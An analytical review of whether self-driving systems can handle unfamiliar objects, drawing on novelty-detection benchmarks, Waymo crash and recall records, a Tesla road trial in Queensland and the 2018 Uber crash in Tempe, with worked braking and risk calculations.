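The best reply to Li and colleagues starts from the impossibility results, which show that no method can estimate novelty without assumptions about what is novel. Every practical method therefore has to measure something else that correlates with novelty, much as a smoke alarm detects fire by measuring particles in the air, which usually accompany it. How well familiarity indicates novelty depends on the features.

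Training on more classes can produce features that are better at revealing a new one. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100 and trained one network on the known classes alone. They trained another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, but computed its novelty score from the logits of the ten known classes only. AUROC rose from 75.7 to 88.6 per cent, though neither network had seen the novel classes. With the extra classes, some features became more specialised, and a few responded to hardly any of the known images. A more specialised deer feature, for example, is less likely to respond to a kangaroo.

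Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps. Their DINOv2 result can also be read as fairly encouraging, because an oracle could separate most of the novel images from the known ones using features the network had learned without being told what would count as novel. Garov and Chaudhuri had earlier suggested that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties that the theory's worst cases lack.

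The criticism is therefore convincing against a network trained only on a short list of classes, but weaker against one trained broadly. It remains serious for unfamiliar objects that closely resemble known ones, as a kangaroo resembles a deer.

### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would use a broadly trained network and objects absent from its training data, such as newly invented vehicles and animals with added parts. It would also include half-hidden familiar objects, so that a novelty score could not succeed just by rejecting anything incomplete. Researchers would set the score using only familiar images, then compare it with an oracle trained on labelled examples of the new objects.

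| Oracle | Novelty score | What the system lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Only a rule for saying "none of these" |
| Succeeds | Fails | A score that uses the evidence in the features |
| Fails | Fails | Features that represent the new object |

The first result would support the first view, and the last would favour wider training. Li and colleagues' results for DINOv2 are closest to the middle row. The oracle did fairly well, but the practical scores performed much worse, because choosing the right features required examples of the novelty they were meant to detect.

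## Does wider training leave few enough unfamiliar cases?

The second view requires more than good features such as DINOv2's. Broadly trained systems must also meet so few unfamiliar objects on the road, or handle them so well, that these objects add little to the danger. Two driving benchmarks from late 2026 test how well current systems find objects missing from their training. Crash records and road trials are less direct evidence, but they show how much such failures matter in practice.

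### Boxes, ladders and shopping carts

For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 scenes from a car with a 128-beam lidar and six cameras, some at night or in rain and snow. They placed unfamiliar objects on or beside the road where it was safe, and recorded others they came across in ordinary driving. The objects included cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks and shopping carts, but apparently no animals.

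The systems had to give each lidar point one of 19 known labels or mark it as an outlier. They trained only on scenes without outliers, drawn from this dataset and two others. The test scenes came from different places.

The best system, LIDO, ranked the points quite well, with an AUROC of 91.7 per cent. But a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the outlier points would also have flagged 33 per cent of the known ones. Yan and colleagues chose a threshold on one set of scenes and applied it to another. Points that were both flagged and true outliers made up 1.07 per cent of those that were either. If LIDO still caught 95 per cent of the outlier points, only about one flagged point in 93 was a real outlier. The share is so low because outliers make up a tiny fraction of the points in a scene, as in the earlier example of a hundred novel objects in a million.

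The novelty scores favoured under the first view depended heavily on which network produced them. Using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 76 per cent with one network and 35 per cent with another, which is worse than guessing. Adding cameras to a lidar network raised its score on known classes by 13 points in scenes without outliers but lowered it by 3 points in scenes with outliers.

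These results are discouraging, but they don't test the second view fairly. The networks trained on a modest amount of driving data, not on anything like the captioned images on the web. They also judged each frame separately, while a car can track an object over many frames.

### Alligators and trampolines in Waymo's footage

Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026), in *WayPOP*, tested a much wider range of objects and included broadly trained models. They inserted about 670 different 3D models of things such as alligators, guitars, trampolines and four-legged robots into real recordings from Waymo's cars. A typical object was about a metre long. Their software drew each object from the correct angle for each of five cameras, matched the lighting and updated the lidar data.

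The benchmark's three tasks are to outline and label everything in a single image, to follow objects through the front camera's video, and to follow them across all five cameras. The table shows results for the single-image task, measured by panoptic quality, a score out of 100 for both finding objects and outlining them accurately.

| Method | Type | Known classes | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
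| PoDS | Open-set | 45.1 | 34.6 |
| RbA | Open-set | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Open-set | 46.9 | 27.5 |
| U3HS | Open-set | 32.8 | 9.3 |
| ODISE | Open-vocabulary | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| OpenWorldSAM | Open-vocabulary | 10.8 | 1.0 |

The open-set methods were trained on Waymo's data, while the open-vocabulary models had only their general training. Three more open-vocabulary models scored below 1 on unknown objects.

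Most of the open-vocabulary models failed for a reason that matters to the second view: they still depend on a fixed list of categories, which open vocabularies were meant to remove. Before they compare a region with the prompt, they decide whether it contains an object at all, and they learned to do this from the fixed list. Anything outside the list counted as "void" in training, so the models tend to discard a trampoline before the prompt can have any effect.

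ODISE did much better because it learned from captions instead of a fixed list. This supports the second view, but the result depended on the prompt's wording. ODISE scored 7.7 when the prompt for unfamiliar things was just "unknown object", and 30.9 when it was ten phrases such as "road debris" and "lost cargo".

ODISE also did worse on a second set of inserted objects, which included dragons and fantasy aircraft. Its score fell by 7 points, compared with about 3 for PoDS and RbA. Mohan and colleagues think the first set was easier for ODISE because its objects had recognisable names. If so, broad training would help most with things that people often photograph and describe, and least with the strangest objects.

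Another comparison suggests that wider training helps. PoDS, RbA and Mask2Anomaly were all trained on road scenes with everyday objects pasted in as examples of the unknown. U3HS was trained without such examples and scored far lower. However, it also did worst of the four on known classes, so the missing examples may not fully explain the gap.

The scores may be slightly too high. In a development version, RbA's score on unknown objects fell from 38.0 to 29.9 as the inserted objects became more realistic, which suggests that RbA had partly been detecting bad lighting and missing occlusion. Giving RbA lidar data as well as images raised its score only a little, from 31.9 to 34.1.

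Tracking the objects was also hard. For unknown objects across all five cameras, the best combined score for labelling and tracking was 37.1 out of 100. Even with perfect outlines, a tracker scored only 61.6 for keeping each unknown object's identity consistent.

All the inserted objects stand still, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can follow an unfamiliar thing that changes shape as it moves, predict its path or judge its distance in mid-air. The software in one experiment took advantage of this by assuming that unknown objects never move and that their lowest pixels show where they touch the ground, which it used to locate them. This raised the front camera's score for consistent identity from 59.9 to 68.4, but both assumptions would fail for a hopping kangaroo, which moves and leaves the ground.

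### Errors that more data has not removed

The largest general models were trained far more widely than anything in these two benchmarks, and they still make mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try.

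Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). In 8 per cent, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed, much as a model might report four legs on an animal with five.

Letting a model reason for longer did little to correct its perception. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got four related questions right on every try. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, this figure rose by 42 points for mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 for visual ones.

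The 73 per cent is approximate because an AI judge assigned the causes. It also depends on the mix of questions, 58 per cent of which included a picture, and at least one model had already got each question wrong. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a harder visual test, attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to perception and another 41 per cent to inferring things the picture doesn't show, such as motion or intent. Failing to predict a kangaroo's next hop would be a failure of the second kind.

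Both tests show that very wide training still leaves errors about ordinary things. Neither is about driving or unfamiliar objects, so they don't show how often a broadly trained car would misread something new.

### Waymo's crash record

The best road evidence for the second view is Waymo's safety record. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

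Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human rate, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated, and these were also down by 82 per cent.

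This is the company's own analysis, but its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers did, but that in Austin their crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

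Waymo's injury rate could hardly be so low if unfamiliar objects often caused injuries on these streets, so the record supports the view that few dangerous unfamiliar cases remain in places the company knows well. But it doesn't show that wide training is the reason, since lidar, detailed maps, remote assistants and the absence of drunk driving could also keep the rate low.

The record also provides little evidence about rare objects. Nearly half of the reduction came from crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. Other cars are about the most familiar things on the road. The published list of crash types has no entry for animals, and Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes.

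### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district described a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road", according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

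Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. A car would stop for a bus, then drive on because the software classified the car as blocking the bus's way. Waymo had finished installing a fix by 17 November 2025, and it knew of no collisions.

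The incidents continued. Education Week (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but some illegal passes may go uncited.

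The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is conducting its own investigation. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January, after the fix. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

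School buses are familiar objects, so these failures are weak evidence about novel classes. But they do count against the idea that enough experience with an object makes a car safe around it. Waymo's cars had encountered a great many school buses, and a change to the prediction software still made the cars behave worse around them. In the January case, the car seems to have tentatively reached the right answer, and a person wrongly overruled it.

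### A hundred days in Queensland

Zuduo Zheng, an engineering professor at the University of Queensland, tested a different system on Australian roads. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) describes using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in a Model Y every day for more than 100 days, with a person ready to take over. Zheng's team recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the software showed an important limitation. Every trip needed at least one intervention.

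Most of the events happened in everyday situations. The car weaved from side to side at a small neighbourhood bridge, and the team had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time at school zones and other places where the speed limit changes with the time of day. The car also mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. That error is similar to Dietterich's Onewheel example, though e-scooters are common enough that Tesla's training data probably included some.

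If the same is true elsewhere, collecting footage of ever rarer objects would not solve most of these problems. More footage of ordinary Australian roads might solve some of them, which would fit the second view. But school zones are familiar to driving systems, so the fault there may be in how the software applies a rule.

The trial covered one supervised system in one region, and the people using the car decided what counted as an event. Zheng doesn't report the distance driven or compare the system with a human driver, so the 500 events can't be turned into a rate or compared with Waymo's.

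The team's public archive, *First-hand Reports*, lists 64 good and bad events up to April 2026, and none involves a kangaroo. The car slowed almost to a stop for a puppy running beside the road and edged carefully around a white ibis. It handled the ibis well, whether or not it had a label for it. Since 62 of the 64 events took place on suburban roads, we can infer little from the absence of kangaroos about how the car would handle one.

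### How a good average can hide a bad failure

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still be dangerous around one kind of object. Its overall rate is

R = R_0 + Σ_k e_k c_k

where R_0 is the rate from everything familiar, e_k is the number of encounters with unfamiliar object k per million miles, and c_k is the chance that an encounter ends in an injury crash. If e_k is small enough, even a very large c_k hardly changes R.

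Suppose Waymo's software handled kangaroos so badly that one encounter in five ended in an injury crash. The table compares three places where its cars might drive, using the human rate from Waymo's five urban areas for all three.

| Kangaroo encounters | Injury crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| One per 10 million miles | 0.69 | 82% fewer |
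| One per 10,000 miles | 20.67 | 5.5 times as many |

In the second row, the fleet would have met about 27 kangaroos in 271 million miles and crashed into five or six of them, too few to change the headline figure. In the third row, the same software would do far worse than the human benchmark. People also hit kangaroos, so the human crash rate on such a road would be higher than the benchmark, and the gap would be smaller.

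The school-bus incidents hardly affect the average either, because a crash rate includes only crashes, and none of the cars that passed a bus is known to have hit anyone.

### Data that would separate the views

A fleet operator could learn more from counting encounters than from counting crashes. For each kind of object, the operator would log how often cars met it, how often they nearly hit it, and whether the training data included it at the time. The operator could then check the second view's prediction that more varied training helps even with kinds of object that are still missing from the training data.

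The log would also show what share of surprises are still the first of their kind, which would indicate how heavy Koopman's tail is on real roads. Waymo and Tesla could probably calculate this share from their own records, but neither appears to have published it.

Road data on any single rare object accumulate too slowly. A fleet would need 299 encounters without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one encounter in 100 ends in a crash. If it met the object once every 10 million miles, it would have to drive about 3 billion miles, 11 times Waymo's total to June 2026.

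A benchmark could show sooner whether wider training leaves few enough unfamiliar cases. Researchers would train the same network on 20 categories, then 200, then 2,000, and test each version on the same unfamiliar objects at the same false-alarm rate. The test objects would also have to move. DriveOSS and WayPOP compare different methods, so they can't separate the effect of wider training from that of a better design. If the miss rate levelled off while still high, a car would need some other protection from whatever its training had left out.

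## Can a vehicle act safely around something it cannot identify?

One such protection is for the car to avoid any solid object in its way, whether or not it can identify the object. The third and fourth views differ on whether the car must also know what the object may do next. A fatal crash in 2018 is the best-documented case for comparing them, because investigators published the label the software gave the victim at each moment and the path it predicted for her.

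### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road but kept looking down at a phone streaming a television show. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

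NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted movement. The software labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal, such as following its lane, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

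| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
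| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

With 1.5 seconds left, the software treated the woman as stationary and planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, toward the car's planned path, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

Only hard braking could then have helped, and the software suppressed it for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking violently for emergencies that the software sometimes detected but that didn't exist. After that second, the car was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

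Uber's software therefore already had what the first view requires, a label for things it couldn't identify. The label didn't make the car safer, because the software assumed that an object with that label would stay where it was. The familiar labels did no better, since "bicycle" led the software to expect someone riding along the lane. Even if the software had labeled her a pedestrian, it wouldn't have assigned her an explicit goal, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. But if it had kept that label, it could have predicted her path from her speed.

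The software had categories for both pedestrians and bicycles, so the woman didn't strictly belong to a novel class. Uber also knew people might cross between junctions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for people who crossed that way.

### Would a steady track have been enough?

A supporter of the third view can argue that the car needed only a record of where the woman had been, not a better understanding of her. The car was 74 m away when she entered the lane next to its own, 3.9 seconds before impact. If the lanes were 3.7 m wide and the car hit her in the middle of its lane, she covered about 5.5 m in that time, at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s. The lidar had already been detecting her for 1.3 seconds when she entered the adjacent lane, and at that pace she would have moved about 1.8 m sideways. Software that kept those positions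 and extended the line would have predicted that she would walk in front of the car.

To stop within 74 m from 45 mph, a car must slow at about 2.7 m/s². The one-second delay applied only when a situation required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking, so it wouldn't have applied here. If the software had kept the track and used it to predict her path, she would probably have survived, even if the label had stayed "other".

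Removing the delay alone would have helped much less. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's software also prevented braking from increasing faster than 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, a car that began braking at once would still have hit her at about 34 mph. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

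A Volvo simulation is good evidence for braking late rather than not at all, but it doesn't test braking for something unidentified, because Volvo's system classified the woman as a pedestrian before it braked. The XC90 came with this emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

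After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The company also removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash it couldn't prevent, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from Tempe, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result doesn't show which change mattered most, because Uber made the changes together and the new software also got the label right.

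The argument from tracking works in Tempe because the woman walked steadily, but a kangaroo standing on the verge may suddenly leap. Extending its track predicts that it will stay there. Until it leaps, the software would be making the same assumption that Uber's software made about everything labelled "other".

### Animals that Waymo's cars have hit

Waymo's cars track objects well but still collide with animals. By December 2025, NHTSA had recorded at least 14 such collisions since 2021, and its records for the first half of 2026 include at least four more. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,437 crashes of automated cars and other light vehicles from all companies between July 2021 and June 2025. In 21 of them, the vehicle ran into a pedestrian or an animal.

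These counts don't give a collision rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the data are not adjusted for miles driven, and a company can file a report before verifying the details. The companies also write the descriptions themselves.

Some descriptions do help separate a failure to recognise an animal from a lack of time to stop. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026) describes a raccoon running in front of a Waymo travelling at 49 mph in Texas. The car slowed to yield but still hit it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) describes the same sequence at 28 mph with a domestic animal in Los Angeles. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), a Waymo was travelling at 16 mph in San Francisco when a dog came out in front of it from between two parked cars. The car began to slow and steer left, but the dog kept going and ran into its front right side.

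In all three cases, the car responded before the collision, so it must have detected something, but it ran out of time. Identifying the object correctly wouldn't necessarily have helped. In 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco, and Guzman (2023) reported the company's initial finding that the system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact".

In May 2026 a Waymo travelling at 48 mph hit a deer that had run into the road from the right in Burlingame, California. NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026) doesn't mention the car slowing. The car may have failed to detect the deer, or the deer may have appeared too late for the car to respond.

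NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) describes a better candidate for a detection failure, in which a Waymo travelling at 20 mph in San Francisco hit a domestic animal in its lane. The report does not mention the animal running out or the car slowing. At that speed, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs only about 10 m to stop. But the description is very short and may omit something important, such as a parked car that blocked the view.

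According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), a cat walked up to a Waymo that had stopped for passengers in October 2025 and sat partly under its front corner. The car later hit the cat at low speed. Stopping distance hardly mattered here. If the sensors had detected the cat as it approached, the car's software needed to keep track of the fact that it had gone under the bumper and not come out. This is a tracking problem, as in Tempe, but here the object went out of view rather than changing labels.

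The movement of objects that can't move by themselves can also be hard to predict. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13565* (2026), an SUV hit a trash can on a road in Mesa, Arizona, and sent it rolling across the lanes. A Waymo travelling at 65 mph then hit the can. It would have been reasonable to predict that the can would stay still until the SUV reached it. To do better, software would have needed to predict the first collision and how it would move the can.

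None of these descriptions includes when the car first detected the object, how it labeled the object or when it first braked, all of which the NTSB published for Tempe. The Waymo cases therefore show only that at least some of the cars had detected the animals they hit, so better recognition alone would not have prevented every collision.

### Slowing for water without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to drive through, but it only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" for such water.

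This is a problem for the simplest version of the third view, because the car had already detected the hazard. It lacked either a good estimate of the water's depth or a rule to stop when the estimate was uncertain. Measuring the distance to the water's surface doesn't give its depth, and a flooded lane may look like unusually flat, empty road.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather in which they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This did not require the cars to have a better understanding of water. The permanent remedy was still under development in May 2026, according to NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*.

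Several Waymos stalled in traffic on flooded San Francisco streets after heavy rain in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). If they stopped to avoid the water, that was probably safer than driving into it, but a stopped car can block other traffic, including ambulances. A rule that a car must stop whenever it is uncertain moves some of the risk onto other people.

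### The cost of needless braking

Uber's delay was a bad solution to a real problem, which is that needless braking endangers the traffic behind. In December 2025 a Waymo stopped while entering an intersection in San Francisco because it had detected a collision with a bird. A car then approached from behind and the two collided, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13486*.

Rear-end crashes are the most common kind for automated vehicles, and in the reports that Wiacek analysed, the automated vehicle was the one hit from behind in 97 per cent of them. But it was usually standing still, often at a red light. It was slowing down in only about 50 of the 411 cases in which the automated system was driving and the vehicle's movement was recorded, and some of that braking must have been necessary.

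More recent crashes look similar. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 48 of them. The Waymo was stopped at a light or stop sign in 24 of those 48 crashes and moving in 13.

So needless braking doesn't seem to cause many crashes now. That is weak evidence about what would happen if cars braked hard for everything they couldn't identify, because the companies have already tuned their cars not to.

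Speed largely determines how hard the choice is. Suppose a car detects an unidentified object 40 m ahead in its path. It takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². The table compares a car that brakes at once with one that first spends a second checking whether the object is real.

| Speed | Stopping distance, no check | Stopping distance, one-second check | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
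| 25 mph | 14.5 m | 25.7 m | Stops 14 m short |
| 45 mph | 39.0 m | 59.1 m | Hits the object at 37 mph |

At 25 mph, the car could spend more than two seconds checking and still stop. At 45 mph, it has about a twentieth of a second, so it must either brake for many false alarms or risk hitting something real. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its tests to 25 mph and reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. The result is encouraging, but at that speed software can usually wait for more evidence.

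The car could also slow gently while it checks, instead of braking fully or not at all. If it is travelling at 45 mph and slows at 2 m/s² during the one-second check, it hits the object at about 30 mph instead of 37. If the alarm is false, a driver following 20 m (one second) behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows at the same rate, loses about 3 m of that gap. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² until it stopped, the same driver would have hit it at a relative speed of about 23 mph, even when braking just as hard.

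### How far an unnamed object might move

The calculation above assumes that the object is already in the way. The two views differ more over things beside the road. A car could treat anything it can't identify as able to move in front of it, but it would have to assume some top speed. If that speed is u, the car's speed is v and its stopping distance is d, the car takes d/v seconds to cover its stopping distance without braking. In that time the object can move

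w = ud/v

The car must therefore start to slow for any unidentified object at that distance ahead and within w of its path. With the same reaction time and braking as before, w comes to:

| What the object might be | Assumed top speed | w at 25 mph | w at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | 0 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |
| Person walking | 1.4 m/s | 1.8 m | 2.7 m |
| Large animal running | 10 m/s | 13 m | 19 m |

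Uber's software in effect used the first row for everything labelled "other". A car that used the last row would be much safer around kangaroos, but at 45 mph it would have to slow for every unidentified shape within 19 m of its lane. On many roads, it would be slowing almost continuously. Designers who hold the third view can avoid this by making the car drive slowly everywhere or by accepting some risk from fast animals.

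Knowing even a little about the object helps a great deal. If the software can tell that a shape is a mattress, it can drop the margin. If the shape is some kind of large animal, there is good reason to slow down, even if the software can't tell a kangaroo from a deer. So the fourth view is right that the car needs to know what an object may do, but a broad category and a limit on how fast the object can move might provide most of that knowledge. On the flooded road, the car similarly needs to know how deep the water could be.

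A full explanation of the kind described earlier would matter most when the broad category sets the wrong limits on how an object might move. For example, the rule that things without legs or wheels don't move holds for the trash can in Mesa only until something hits it.

### A test with the names removed

Researchers could start by rerunning Uber's original software on the Tempe recording with one change at a time. In the first run, the software would keep the woman's earlier positions and extend her track while labeling her "other" throughout. The second run would correct only the label, and the third would remove only the delay. If the car stopped in time in the first run, as the arithmetic suggests it would, that would confirm that it didn't need to identify her.

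A person walking steadily is easy to predict, so the main test should use objects that change how they move. On a closed track, researchers could use moving dummies of animals that the software had never been trained on, including some that stand still and then leap, along with mattresses, rolling trash cans and plastic bags. They would compare three versions of the same car. The first would use only each object's position, size and track. The second would also use a broad category, such as "animal", with limits on how fast its members can move. The third would build an explanation of the object's movement and use it to predict what the object will do next.

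All three versions would have to brake needlessly at the same rate in ordinary traffic, because otherwise one could avoid collisions just by stopping for everything. Researchers would then count collisions and measure impact speeds at 25 and 45 mph. If the version without categories did as well as the others at both speeds, detecting an obstacle would be enough. If it did worse only at 45 mph and only with dummies that leap from a standstill, a car could do without identification by slowing down. It would need to know what an object might do only if it had to drive faster. If the last version did better than the one with broad categories, that would be the first direct evidence that explaining an unfamiliar object makes a car safer around it.
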